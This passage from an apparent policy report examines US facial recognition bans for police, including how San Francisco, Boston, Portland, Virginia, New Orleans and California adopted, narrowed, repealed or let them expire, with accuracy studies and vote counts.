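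Those ratios come mainly from comparing one photograph with another, as a phone does when it unlocks. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019), which relays NIST's announcement, reports that database searches also produced more false positives for African American women. But for some of the most accurate search algorithms, Grother and colleagues could not detect a difference in false positives between groups. The Security Industry Association (2020), which lobbies for vendors, used this result to dispute that the technology is inherently biased. The association was right about the best products, but a city had no assurance that its police would use one of them.

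The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested facial recognition on legislators in order to persuade them. In 2018 it used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them. In 2019 it compared all 120 California legislators with 25,000 arrest photographs and got false matches for 26, according to ACLU of Northern California's *Facial Recognition Technology Falsely Identifies 26 California Legislators with Mugshots*. One was Phil Ting, the sponsor of the state's body-camera bill. More than half of the 26 were people of color, but the ACLU did not give the share of people of color in the whole legislature, which is needed to infer bias.

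Amazon accused the ACLU of misusing the product. The ACLU had kept the default setting, which reports a match at 80% confidence, while Amazon recommended at least 99% for police (Route Fifty's *Facial Recognition Software Incorrectly Flags 26 State Lawmakers as Criminals, ACLU Says* (2019) reports both sides). The objection has force because the setting matters a great deal in a large database. The ACLU's test involved three million comparisons, 25,000 for each legislator. If every comparison had the same independent chance of a false match, a chance of about one in 100,000 would be enough to wrongly match 26 legislators. At that rate, a search of 1.6 million mugshots would return about 16 wrong faces. But Amazon had chosen the default, and the software let police departments keep it.

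Many police searches use no threshold. Grother and colleagues describe investigative searches in which the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, for an officer to examine. If the person in the photograph is not in the database, all 50 are wrong, and avoiding a false match depends on the officer rejecting them. NIST did not test how well officers do this.

### What the 2020 protests added

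A Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on May 25, 2020, and protests against police violence spread across the country. Boston's council had already sent its proposed ban to committee on May 6, so the killing did not prompt the proposal. The ordinance's introductory clauses, printed in Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020), mention surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic, facial recognition's lower accuracy on Black and Asian American faces, and the bans in neighboring towns.

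The protests gave supporters a new example of how police might use the technology. Ricardo Arroyo, one of the ban's two sponsors, said before the hearing that surveillance could chill free speech at a time of marches and protests. The council passed the ban within a month of Floyd's death. Boston might well have passed it anyway, since five other Massachusetts municipalities had one, but the timing fits Birkland's account of focusing events.

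The advocates were well organized. Groups working for civil rights, racial justice, immigrants, LGBTQ people and the homeless supported San Francisco's ban. Supporters of California's body-camera bill included criminal defense lawyers, a local branch of the NAACP and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. In Boston, the teachers' union testified, and the ACLU of Massachusetts wrote on behalf of more than 10,000 members and supporters in the city. Crockford and Falcon-Morano (2020), in *Proposed Ordinance Banning Face Surveillance in the City of Boston*, called the technology "dystopian, biased, anti-democratic". Most of these organizations existed for other purposes and already had members and staff, so the advocates did not face Olson's problem of organizing the general public from nothing.

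The bans faced weaker opposition than the votes suggest. Boston's police commissioner testified, but the committee heard that the department did not use facial recognition because it considered the technology unreliable. The department mainly asked to keep video software that could search footage for objects, with the face features switched off. Like Swiss farmers with genetically modified crops, the Boston police were giving up something they did not use. Vendors also had little influence in some places. In 2021, Virginia's legislators passed a ban through a process that limited input from developers. By then, several of the largest vendors had already paused their sales to police. The legislators undid the ban a year later.

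New Orleans had the most contentious debate. The city had denied for years that its police used facial recognition, until The Lens, a local news site, reported in November 2020 that detectives were having searches run by the state police and the FBI. Superintendent Shaun Ferguson told the council he had not known. He called the software "a tool in the toolbox" and compared its mistakes to those of eyewitnesses. According to WWNO (2020), a local radio station, the police wanted time to write a policy, and a council member moved to postpone the vote until January. The council passed the ban 6 to 1 instead, after dropping most of a broader plan to oversee city surveillance.

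Wide majorities like these are a poor sign that a restriction will last if the people with the most to lose were absent or did not yet know they wanted the technology, although Patashnik links such majorities to lasting reform.

### Three ordinances compared

San Francisco, Boston and Portland all set out to stop their own departments from using facial recognition, but they wrote quite different rules. The table uses San Francisco's current text.

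| | San Francisco | Boston | Portland, Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | City departments, except federally regulated parts of the airport and port | City departments and anyone acting for the city, including contractors and vendors | City bureaus |
| What they may not do | Obtain, keep, access or use the technology on city-issued software or devices, or information from it | Obtain, keep, possess, access or use any such system or information from it, or arrange for others to do so for the city | Acquire, evaluate or use the technology, knowingly request or use information from it, or direct others to use it for the city |
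| Main exceptions | Unsolicited information, if logged; built-in features that staff do not use; the district attorney and sheriff, if they certify a need | Evidence about a specific crime that the city neither produced nor requested; unlocking devices; a federal law on missing children | Unlocking devices; face detection on social media; blurring faces in recordings before release |
| Remedy | Lawsuit, with legal fees for a successful plaintiff | Lawsuit by any person for a court order, with legal fees; discipline for employees | Lawsuit by an injured person for a court order, after 30 days' notice |
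| End date | None | None | When the city adopts a wider privacy framework |

In all three cities, the ban on "use" covers more than running the software. A Boston officer who asks a state agency to run a search breaks the ordinance, because it also covers information that a search produces. But if the agency runs the search on its own initiative and passes on a name, the officer may use it. New Orleans tried to close that gap by also excluding evidence produced "with the knowledge of" a city official. EFF opposes any such exception because it invites evasion, and found that 12 of the 17 communities had none.

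San Francisco's ban, the first in the United States, originally forbade city departments to obtain any face recognition technology. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology*, the ordinance as introduced, defined the technology so broadly that it covered ordinary phones that unlock by face. In December 2019, within seven months of the ban, the board limited it to city-issued software and devices and added exceptions for built-in features, for a reason unrelated to crime or vendor lobbying.

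Anyone can sue under Boston's ordinance, and a judge must award legal fees to a plaintiff who wins, but the remedies do not include damages. The rule excluding unlawfully obtained evidence applies only to the city's own proceedings, so it does not cover criminal trials, which take place in state courts. Portland lets only an injured person sue, and only after the city bureau has had 30 days to correct the violation. Someone whose face the police have searched will rarely find out. Portland was much tougher on businesses. A companion ordinance, City of Portland's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, bars them from using the technology in places open to the public and lets an injured person collect at least $1,000 for each day of violation.

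Portland's rule for city bureaus, which the city called a ban, is closer to a moratorium. The City of Portland's *Prohibit the acquisition and use of Face Recognition Technologies* keeps the rule in place until the city adopts a comprehensive framework for handling data and privacy. Without a deadline for the framework, the prohibition continues by default, which gives supporters of the technology a reason to help write the framework and opponents a reason to delay it.

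### A fixable defect or a lasting danger

Supporters made two arguments for these laws. The error argument was that the software misidentifies people, especially Black people and women, and so leads police to the wrong suspects. The surveillance argument was that governments should not be able to identify anyone from a photograph or follow people by their faces, however accurate the software is. When Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, announced the test on California's legislators, he made the surveillance argument, saying that facial recognition on body cameras would be a disaster "regardless of the technology's accuracy", but the headline was about the 26 errors.

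Most councils objected to both the technology's errors and the surveillance it allowed. San Francisco's supervisors found that it would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live free of continuous government monitoring. Boston's committee chair relied more on error, concluding that the ban would protect residents from the technology's "unreliable and discriminatory tendencies". Portland's council conceded in its ordinance that tests of bias showed progress.

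The disagreement became public in New Orleans. Some council members who supported the ban said the city could prohibit the technology until it had a proper policy or until the software became more reliable and less biased. Marvin Arnold of Eye on Surveillance, which had helped draft the ordinance, replied that "waiting until this is fixed is just missing the point", because racism would keep producing biased software, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. Arnold was still objecting to the software's errors, but predicted that nobody would fix them.

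In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies from *Gender Shades* and found that within seven months all had released new versions, which cut the error rate on darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon, which the original study had not named, still misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. Publicity seems to have led the companies it targeted to improve.

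Recognition software was already accurate on good photographs. In September 2019 NIST reported that the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches for a good portrait among 12 million people. *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (ID Tech Wire, 2024) gives a best miss rate of 0.15% by July 2024 on a stricter measure, which allows a false match in only one of every thousand searches for people not in the database. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, says its latest entry makes over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in NIST's test of visa and border photographs.

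NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with figures updated in March 2025, still lists differences in false positives by age, sex and region of birth, even with excellent photographs. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) describes an experiment that degraded synthetic faces to resemble police images. Errors rose, especially for marginalized race and gender groups, although the software remained more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. A better algorithm does not help when the culprit is missing from the database, because the officer still receives a list of innocent people, and a larger database will contain closer look-alikes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), a study of lineups that include such look-alikes, cites a count of more than a dozen wrongful arrests that followed police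 reliance on the technology.

The error argument is weaker than in 2019 but still has some force. It is politically vulnerable because better software can undercut it. Suppose a city council bans searches because 20 of every 1,000 point to an innocent person. If new software reduces that number to two, opponents can accept everything the council said and still ask for repeal. They don't have to persuade anyone to care less about wrongful arrests, and legislators can change sides without admitting a mistake. Each round of NIST results also gives vendors a new opportunity to argue for repeal. The ban on supersonic flight became vulnerable in the same way once Boom Supersonic had flown faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground.

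Advocates of restrictions who lead with the software's errors are relying on a problem that their opponents are working to fix. Greater accuracy would weaken that argument but strengthen the one about surveillance, because a system that makes fewer mistakes is more useful for tracking protesters.

There were good reasons to argue from error rates. They are concrete, and they persuade people who have no objection to accurate surveillance. Frank Noto, president of the community group Stop Crime SF, wanted regulation and preferred a moratorium to a ban. He told the ABA Journal, in *As facial recognition software becomes more ubiquitous*, that "to say you're going to ban it forever is stupid". A council that needed votes from people like Noto could win them more easily by talking about defects. Opposing surveillance itself means persuading voters to give up a tool that works, which is much harder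 when they are frightened of crime.

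## Repeal in Virginia and New Orleans, 2021–2022

Virginia's legislators restricted police use of facial recognition in 2021 and lifted the restriction a year later. From July 1, 2021, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2021) barred local and campus police from buying or using the technology unless a later statute expressly authorized it. Departments already using it had to stop. The act had no end date, but Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reports that several lawmakers later described it as a temporary measure that gave them time to evaluate the technology. The act did not cover the state police, who could compare a photograph of an unknown person with a database of mugshots.

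### The vendors' return

Vendors had little say in the 2021 act. Their lobbying group, the Security Industry Association, complained in *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) that it passed quickly and with little review at the peak of the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2022, the companies' lobbyists came prepared to advance a bill that better balanced individual liberties with the needs of investigators, said Scott Surovell, the Democratic senator who sponsored the replacement. Lashrecse Aird, the former delegate who had led the 2021 effort, told Reuters in a report carried by Insurance Journal that the companies wanted a model for defeating bans across the country. "It's progress, but I don't know," she said of the new law.

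Both accounts can be true. The association's members included Clearview AI, Idemia and Motorola Solutions, which hoped for a larger share of the $124 billion that state and local governments spend on policing each year. Police contracts became more important to Clearview in May 2022, when it settled a privacy lawsuit by agreeing not to sell its main system to private American buyers. That month, the Security Industry Association's *U.S. States and Cities Rethinking Bans, Setting Rules for Law Enforcement Use* (2022) called developments in Virginia and elsewhere an encouraging sign and used Portland, Oregon, to illustrate the drawbacks of a ban. So the vendors promoted Virginia's law as a model, whether or not they had planned to from the start.

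In the legislature, supporters talked less about crime statistics than about particular crimes, such as those of a serial murderer known in the press as the "shopping cart killer" and an unsolved murder at a cash machine in Falls Church. Christian Quinn, a retired police major, testified that police had used the software in thousands of cases with "no misidentifications or negative outcomes". He said it had helped clear one suspect, who had been in jail at the time of the crime. Quinn's claim is hard to assess because a department may never learn that an abandoned lead pointed to the wrong person.

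Delegate Marcia Price, who opposed the bill, cited the case of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after software wrongly matched his driver's license photograph with grainy footage of a shoplifter. Both parties split on the bill, which won 54 votes in the 100-member House and 27 in the 40-member Senate, including the votes of every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus. The legislature passed it on March 10, 2022, eight months after the ban took effect, and police could use the technology again from July 1.

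### What the replacement required

Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) was much longer than the act it replaced.

| | 2021 near-ban | 2022 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Local and campus police | No purchase or use without a new statute | Use for 14 listed purposes |
| State police | Not covered | The same 14 purposes |
| Warrants | Any future authorizing statute had to require one for access to the data | No warrant needed for a search |
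| Control of the system | Any future statute had to keep it with the police department alone | Police may use commercial services, within limits |
| Public reporting | None | Yearly report on searches and results |
| Penalty for misuse | None | Misdemeanor; dismissal after a second violation |
| End date | None | July 1, 2026 |

The 2021 legislators had tried to set terms for any law that followed theirs, but their successors deleted those terms, as any legislature can.

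The replacement's best-known feature was an accuracy test, which required software to score at least 98% true positives on one or more relevant sets of photographs in tests by NIST, with "minimal" variation by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. The software could therefore miss up to two in every hundred correct matches. The act set no figure for false positives, which NIST had found to differ most between groups. NIST usually measures true positives while holding false positives to a fixed overall rate. This gives some protection, but a low overall rate can hide a much higher rate for a particular group.

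The state's purchasing officials made the test somewhat harder. According to the Virginia Department of General Services, every algorithm they approved had reached 98% on at least five sets of one-to-one comparisons or on three sets of database searches. Software could therefore qualify on one-to-one comparisons alone, a task closer to unlocking a phone than to searching mugshots.

The act also barred police from tracking an identified person's movements in public in real time and from building a face database out of live video. It is unclear from that wording whether the ban covers a camera that identifies someone once and does not follow them.

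Police could not cite a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause, the standard for obtaining an arrest or search warrant, although defendants could use a match as evidence of innocence. This limit keeps officers from arresting someone based on a match alone, but it can also hide the software's role from the judge. An officer could put the matched person's photograph in a lineup and then cite only the witness's choice in the affidavit.

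### New Orleans

The New Orleans ban of December 2020 covered facial recognition, predictive policing, devices that imitate cell towers and software that tracks people by characteristics such as clothing. Violence rose soon afterwards, and Reuters reported in May 2022 that the city had 67% more homicide reports over two years than over the two years before. The city had 145 murders in the first half of 2022, far more per resident than any other American city, according to Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022). The city's police force had meanwhile shrunk to its smallest size in decades.

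Mayor LaToya Cantrell and Police Superintendent Shaun Ferguson campaigned for months to lift the ban. Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) reports that the NOLA Coalition, a partnership of more than a hundred businesses and local groups formed with the stated aim of reducing violent crime, made repeal one of its first demands. Jason Williams had helped write the ban as a council member, but by 2022 he was district attorney and told the council that facial recognition "could be an amazing tool".

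Civil liberties groups brought in national allies after losing in Virginia. EPIC (2022), a privacy organization, joined a coalition letter arguing that the banned technologies had no demonstrated effect on crime. In response, police sergeant David Barnes told the council about a suspected serial rapist whose image detectives had obtained during the ban. The Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) recounts that they identified him much later through DNA, after another abduction and rape. Nobody can know whether a search would have found him sooner, but the story was far more vivid than the coalition's argument about missing evidence.

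On July 21, 2022, the council voted 4 to 2 to let the police use facial recognition, and the mayor signed the ordinance a week later. Helena Moreno, who opposed repeal, was absent, so a full council would probably have split 4 to 3. Five of the seven members had joined since the council passed the ban, so repeal required few members to change their minds.

The ordinance let detectives request a search only when investigating violent crime, and they had to send the photograph to a center run from state police headquarters because the city's police had no software of their own. A match alone could not justify an arrest, and the ordinance still prohibited general surveillance. A public draft of the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* ruled out arrests based only on a match combined with a lineup identification, which Virginia's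 law did not.

Moreno and the two members who had voted against repeal then proposed more limits, including a requirement that a judge or magistrate approve each request. The criminal court judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough, and the council dropped that requirement, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). One member of the public asked why the council had approved a technology that judges did not understand. The version the council passed unanimously on August 4 required quarterly reports on requests and arrests and barred searches in investigations of abortion or consensual sex between adults.

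### Vermont's exception

Vermont narrowed its restriction instead of repealing it. The state had imposed a moratorium on police facial recognition in October 2020 as part of a police reform package. Within months, Attorney General TJ Donovan asked for an exception for child sexual exploitation cases, according to VTDigger (2021), a local news site. Investigators in these cases had used the software for years to sort through images on phones and computers they had seized. Under the moratorium, they had to search the devices by hand, and they had a backlog.

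VTDigger reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee backed the exception 5 to 0 in April 2021. The legislature passed it in May. The Security Industry Association cited the episode to argue against bans in general, because legislators had blocked a use that few of them seem to have had in mind.

The exception counts as erosion because it let police resume something the moratorium had stopped, but it probably also protected the rest of the moratorium. Once it passed, opponents could no longer say that the law shielded child abusers, and a year later Reuters still described Vermont as the last state with a nearly complete ban on police use. Switzerland's moratorium on modified crops likewise lasted partly because it allowed research and imports.

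### Did rising crime end the bans?

Rising crime is the usual explanation for these repeals, and it fits New Orleans well but other cities badly. On the same two-year comparison, homicides rose by more than half in Oakland and more than doubled in Portland, Oregon, and in Minneapolis. Oakland and Portland kept their bans, and Minneapolis adopted one in February 2021, when its increase was well under way.

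Portland's ban survived even though the city's government had a specific reason to want the technology. In 2021 the mayor asked the public to film violence at demonstrations and help "unmask" those responsible, according to the Security Industry Association.

In New Orleans, homicides rose, but the mayor, the police superintendent, the district attorney and a business coalition also wanted repeal, and most of the council was new. Rising crime seems to have given repeal's supporters an argument and made others more willing to listen. A handful of cities is too few to separate the effect of violence from that of the campaign, but Portland, Oakland and Minneapolis kept their bans through surges in homicides, so a surge does not end a ban by itself. Other concerns also counted against a ban in West Lafayette, Indiana, where officials twice declined to adopt one, citing the technology's value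 in investigations and, according to the councilor who proposed the ban, worries about police morale.

Virginia legislators seem to have been responding more to what Birkland calls focusing events than to a trend. They could name specific murders, but eight months was too short to measure whether police were solving fewer crimes without the software.

Crime alone does not explain these decisions, because bans did not return as it fell. Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities* puts violent crime in 2025 at or below its 2019 level in the cities it covers and projects a national homicide rate of about 4.0 per 100,000 people, the lowest since records began in 1900. Yet that year New Orleans was discussing whether to expand police use of facial recognition. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that the police superintendent, Anne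 Kirkpatrick, argued for the technology as the city recovered from a terrorist attack on New Year's Day and a jailbreak in May. Opponents of a ban can organize around a frightening event far more easily than its supporters can organize around a gradual fall in crime.

### What the restored searches produced

New Orleans required its police to report on their searches, so the city has unusually good evidence on whether repeal helped. AH Datalytics, a consultant to the council, compiled the results for October 1, 2022, to July 1, 2023, and Verite News obtained them.

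- Detectives made 15 requests, 14 of them to identify a Black man and one to identify a Black woman.
- They cancelled one request after identifying the suspect by other means, and the department's policy ruled out another because it concerned fraud.
- The other 13 searches produced five possible matches.
- Two of the five were bad matches. In a third case police arrested a different man, and two cases were still open.
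- Police arrested none of the people whom the software had matched.

A federal audit covering all of 2023 found only slightly better results. One of 19 requests produced a match that helped investigators, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. Several investigators told the auditors they were reluctant to ask again because answers came slowly and earlier requests had seldom identified anyone. Neither count includes live alerts from Project NOLA, a private camera network that began working with the police in 2023.

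Thirteen searches are too few to prove the software useless. If one search in 20 led to an arrest, 13 searches would still produce no arrests about half the time. The mayor and the NOLA Coalition had argued that repeal would reduce violence in a city that had recorded 145 murders in six months, but 13 searches are far too few to have done that. After the July vote, the ACLU of Louisiana said that the police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted having no evidence that it would reduce violence.

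The best evidence on the other side comes from a peer-reviewed study of 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020, which the German crime-prevention organization Deutscher Präventionstag summarizes in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025). The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compared changes in cities that adopted facial recognition with changes over the same years in cities that had not. For example, if homicides fell from 20 to 16 per 100,000 people in the adopting cities and from 20 to 18 in the others, the estimated effect would be a reduction of two per 100,000. The study found lower rates of felony violence and homicide after police adopted facial recognition, with larger reductions in cities that adopted it earlier. It found no sign that the technology widened racial disparities in arrests for violent offenses.

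However, cities do not adopt police technology at random. A department that buys facial recognition may install cameras or hire analysts in the same years, and the estimated effect of the software would then include theirs. The estimate can also be wrong when cities adopt at different times and the effect grows, because early adopters become part of the comparison group for later ones. The study's results held up in its own robustness tests, and they are better evidence than any single city's experience. But the study measures something different from what New Orleans did, which was to let detectives send occasional requests to another agency and wait for a response.

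### Improvement or defeat

Supporters of Virginia's replacement law argued that it was stricter than the ban. Delegate Jay Leftwich, a sponsor, pointed out that the state police were already using facial recognition and asked colleagues whether they wanted the police to do so "with guardrails or not". He was right about the state police, which the 2021 act had not covered. The new act limited them to a list of permitted uses and imposed reporting duties and criminal penalties.

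The change loosened the rules for local police. ACLU of Virginia's *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* (2022), a letter from six organizations, opposed any police use of facial recognition in principle. Georgetown Law Technology Review's *Virginia’s Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* objected that officers could run a search in any investigation where they had reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause. Other critics wanted police to get a warrant first. The gap in the old law did not by itself justify this replacement, because legislators could have extended the ban to the state police or kept the warrant requirement.

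Rules can restrict use severely if somebody enforces them. Detroit's police ran nine facial recognition searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The department had a written policy from 2019, but the drop came after a 2024 settlement in one of several misidentification lawsuits forced it to tighten its procedures.

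Police in Virginia hardly used their new permission to use facial recognition. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025) found that no police department had reported a search in 2023 or 2024. Surprised, the agency surveyed 199 departments. Of the 154 that gave usable answers, 151 said they had not used the technology, most often because they lacked money or staff, had never considered it or saw no need for it. Fewer blamed the policy and reporting requirements. The other three had used it but did not report it, in two cases to protect continuing investigations.

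The state police, whose searches had been Leftwich's main argument, recorded no searches in either the *2022 Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report* (Virginia State Police, 2024) or the *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (Virginia State Police, 2026). The figures are self-reported, but they suggest that repeal led to very few additional searches. They are also hard to reconcile with the urgency of the 2022 debate. The vendors gained an example to show other legislatures but, at least at first, few customers. One customer was the small city of Bristol, whose police started using Clearview's software in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept. launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*.

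Legislators then let the replacement expire. Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) lists it among the laws ending on July 1, 2026. The 2021 prohibition on facial recognition by campus police is back in force in the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*. The same sunset clause also ended local police's permission to use the technology. The state police again have no such rules, because the 2021 act never covered them.

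Under Virginia's sunset clause, the older ban would return unless the permission to use the software was renewed. Sunset clauses usually put restrictions at risk instead. Few departments depended on the software, so few had a reason to fight for renewal. Nor was there a crime wave to strengthen their case, since homicides in the state fell from 439 to 378 in 2025, according to WTVR (2026), a Richmond television station.

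## Expiry in California and Baltimore, 2019–2023

California and Baltimore, unlike Virginia, attached their sunset clauses to the restrictions themselves. Baltimore's restriction expired on December 31, 2022, and California's expired the next day, without a majority voting to end either one.

### How California's ban became a moratorium

Phil Ting, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced Assembly Bill 1215 (AB 1215) in February 2019 with no end date. It prohibited police from using facial recognition with any camera an officer wears or carries, or on its footage, and anyone could ask a court to enforce it. Officers could still use mobile fingerprint scanners and software that blurs faces before a recording is released. The bill did not restrict searches that start from other photographs, such as a still from a shop's security camera.

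A California bill needs a majority of all members in each chamber, which is 41 of 80 in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The Assembly passed AB 1215 in May 2019 by 45 votes to 17. The Senate then amended it to expire on January 1, 2027, and later moved that date up to January 1, 2023, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2019), which campaigns for states to resist federal power. Ting told CalMatters (2019), a news site, that some senators "had a concern with the length of time".

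The Senate passed the three-year version 22 to 15 on September 11, one vote more than the bill needed (LegiScan, *CA AB1215*, 2019). The Assembly accepted the changes 47 to 21, and the governor signed the bill in October. Ting later said that it had passed only because of the three-year limit. As the bill's sponsor, Ting had a reason to say so, but the margin supports the claim, since a permanent ban would have failed if two of the 22 senators had withheld their votes.

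### What the moratorium stopped

AB 1215 covered facial recognition on both body cameras and handheld devices. No California police agency was using it with body cameras in 2019, according to a USA Today report that the Tenth Amendment Center relays, so that part of the law resembled Boston's ban, which took away something the police did not use. Officers in San Diego County, however, used facial recognition heavily on handheld devices. They photographed people in the field, and software compared each face with about 1.8 million mugshots. At its peak, the regional system ran on 1,300 phones and tablets, and it logged more than 65,000 scans between 2016 and 2018, according to Voice of San Diego (2022). More than 30 agencies had used the system, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2023). The region suspended it on January 1, 2020, to comply with the law.

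If the 65,000 scans cover three full years, the yearly average was about 21,700. At that rate, the three-year moratorium prevented another 65,000 scans in one county. The true figure may be lower, because officers probably stopped fewer people during the pandemic. Officers usually still identified people they could not scan. Captain Jeff Jordon of the San Diego police said officers had to drive people to the station instead, often to use a fingerprint scanner, so the moratorium lengthened some detentions.

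Police lobbyists told legislators that facial recognition had thwarted countless crimes. Yet in 2022 the staff of the Senate Public Safety Committee reported that they had found and received no evidence that the moratorium had significantly hampered police work. This is limited evidence that the moratorium did little harm, because none of the San Diego agencies that Voice of San Diego surveyed had tracked how many scans led to arrests or prosecutions. They therefore had no figures showing that the scans had been useful, and could not have documented the harm from losing them even if it was real.

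In 2023 those agencies had no immediate plans to resume scanning, although they did not rule it out. Restarting would take a decision and, in the city of San Diego, a long procedure under a 2022 surveillance ordinance. The police would have to write a use policy and an impact report, consult residents, go before a privacy board and win a council vote. Officers on federal task forces are exempt from disclosing the technology they use.

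### Two votes short

Senator Steven Bradford, who had presented AB 1215 in the Senate, introduced SB 1038 in February 2022 to make the moratorium permanent. The bill fell two votes short on May 26, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1038* (2022). Bradford had agreed at the last minute to accept a three-year extension instead. "That was still too much time for members to get on board," his legislative director, Christopher Morales, told Voice of San Diego.

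| Senate vote | For | Against | Not voting | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1215, September 2019 | 22 | 15 | 3 | 21 |
| SB 1038, May 2022 | 19 | 9 | 12 | 21 |

Fewer senators voted against the restriction in 2022 than in 2019. Among those who voted, support rose from 59% to 68%. The bill failed because the number of senators not voting quadrupled.

Two of those twelve, Brian Jones and Ben Hueso, had supported the original moratorium, and their votes would have been enough to pass SB 1038 in the Senate. Both were among the legislators Amazon's software had wrongly matched with arrest photographs in the ACLU's 2019 test. Jones's office said he abstained "because the studies are still pending", and Hueso's office gave no reason.

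Circumstances had also changed since 2019. A lobbyist for the state's sheriffs told senators that bans were shortsighted when shootings and brazen thefts were rising. Officials cited federal research showing that the software had become more accurate.

### Who has to find a majority

If the Senate had passed AB 1215 in 2019 without an end date, its opponents would have needed a bill with 21 Senate votes to repeal it in 2022. If the 19 senators who supported SB 1038 had opposed repeal, all 21 others would have had to vote for repeal, including the twelve who did not vote on SB 1038.

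The Assembly voted on a similar restriction in May 2023, and there repeal would have been impossible.

| | Senate, 2022 | Assembly, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the restriction | 19 | 41 |
| Voted against | 9 | 17 |
| Did not vote | 12 | 22 |
| Most votes available for repeal | 21 | 39 |
| Votes needed for repeal | 21 | 41 |

A repeal also has to pass both chambers, so supporters can keep a permanent ban by holding only one, but they need to win both to renew a moratorium.

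The calculation assumes that legislators would have taken the same side on a repeal bill, but some might not have. With a permanent ban in force, police organizations would have had more reason to lobby for repeal, and some of the senators who did not vote on SB 1038 might have sided with them. Virginia's 2021 ban had no end date and lasted only a year. But its opponents had to write a bill, find sponsors and win recorded votes in both chambers, while California's opponents only had to keep three senators in ten from voting.

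A sunset clause also changes what happens when legislators are undecided. Jones was waiting for studies, a reasonable position on a new technology. Waiting would have left a permanent ban in place, but under the sunset clause it ended the moratorium. ACLU California Action, the ACLU's lobbying arm in the state, seems to have understood the problem. In *SB 1038 Messaging* (2022), it told supporters to stress repeatedly that the bill continued "a protective status quo", although the existing moratorium had seven months left to run.

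### Rival bills after the expiry

After the moratorium expired, legislators could bring it back only by passing a new law. Assemblymember Lori Wilson introduced Assembly Bill 1034 in February 2023 to restore it for ten years. More than 50 civil rights and social justice groups supported the bill, and more than 20 law enforcement organizations opposed it.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *AB 1034* (2023), argued strongly for the restriction. It cited a Purdue University dissertation in which error rates reached 100% when the person wearing the camera was moving. It added that officers will always move and that body cameras need wide lenses, which distort faces. The committee still cut the term from ten years to three so that legislators could review any advances in the technology.

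The Assembly passed AB 1034 with 41 votes, the minimum needed, to 17 against. A Senate committee approved it 4 to 1 in June. According to LegiScan's *CA AB1034* (2023), the Senate moved the bill to the inactive file on September 11, 2023, at the request of Senator Steve Glazer. The full Senate never voted on it, and legislators later replaced its text.

Ting had meanwhile stopped asking for a ban. His Assembly Bill 642 (AB 642), for which LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023) lists Bradford as principal coauthor, would have let police use facial recognition under certain conditions. Agencies would have had to publish their policies and report on their searches each year, and police could not have arrested someone based on a match alone. The software would have had to score 98% in NIST's tests, as in Virginia's law. Biometric Update's *California skeptic of facial recognition use by cops now sees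 an opportunity* notes that AB 642 had no sunset clause. The bill would also have allowed police to run live recognition on body cameras, which AB 1215 had prohibited.

The Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting (2023) justified the change in a press release by saying that no limits on police use remained now that AB 1215 had expired. This was somewhat overstated, because AB 1215 had never covered searches that began with other photographs, and the bans in San Francisco, Oakland and several other cities were still in force. But the expiry had clearly weakened Ting's position. Police no longer needed a new law to use facial recognition with officers' cameras, so anyone who wanted even modest conditions had to offer them something.

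On the same day in April 2023, the privacy committee approved Wilson's moratorium 7 to 2 and Ting's permissive bill, AB 642, 9 to 0. StateScoop reports that more than 50 groups opposed Ting's bill. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held it in May, and it went no further.

Ting tried again in 2024 with a much shorter bill, Assembly Bill 1814. It would have prohibited police from relying on a facial recognition match alone for an arrest or search and allowed damages of up to $25,000 for a false arrest. Police chiefs and the Security Industry Association supported it, and the Assembly passed it 70 to 0. CalMatters' *AB 1814* (2024) reproduces a Senate analysis that found the Constitution probably already imposed most of the bill's requirements. Dozens of civil rights groups argued that the bill would only give official approval to a dangerous technology. The Senate Appropriations Committee,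 whose staff had warned of costs to the courts, blocked it on August 15.

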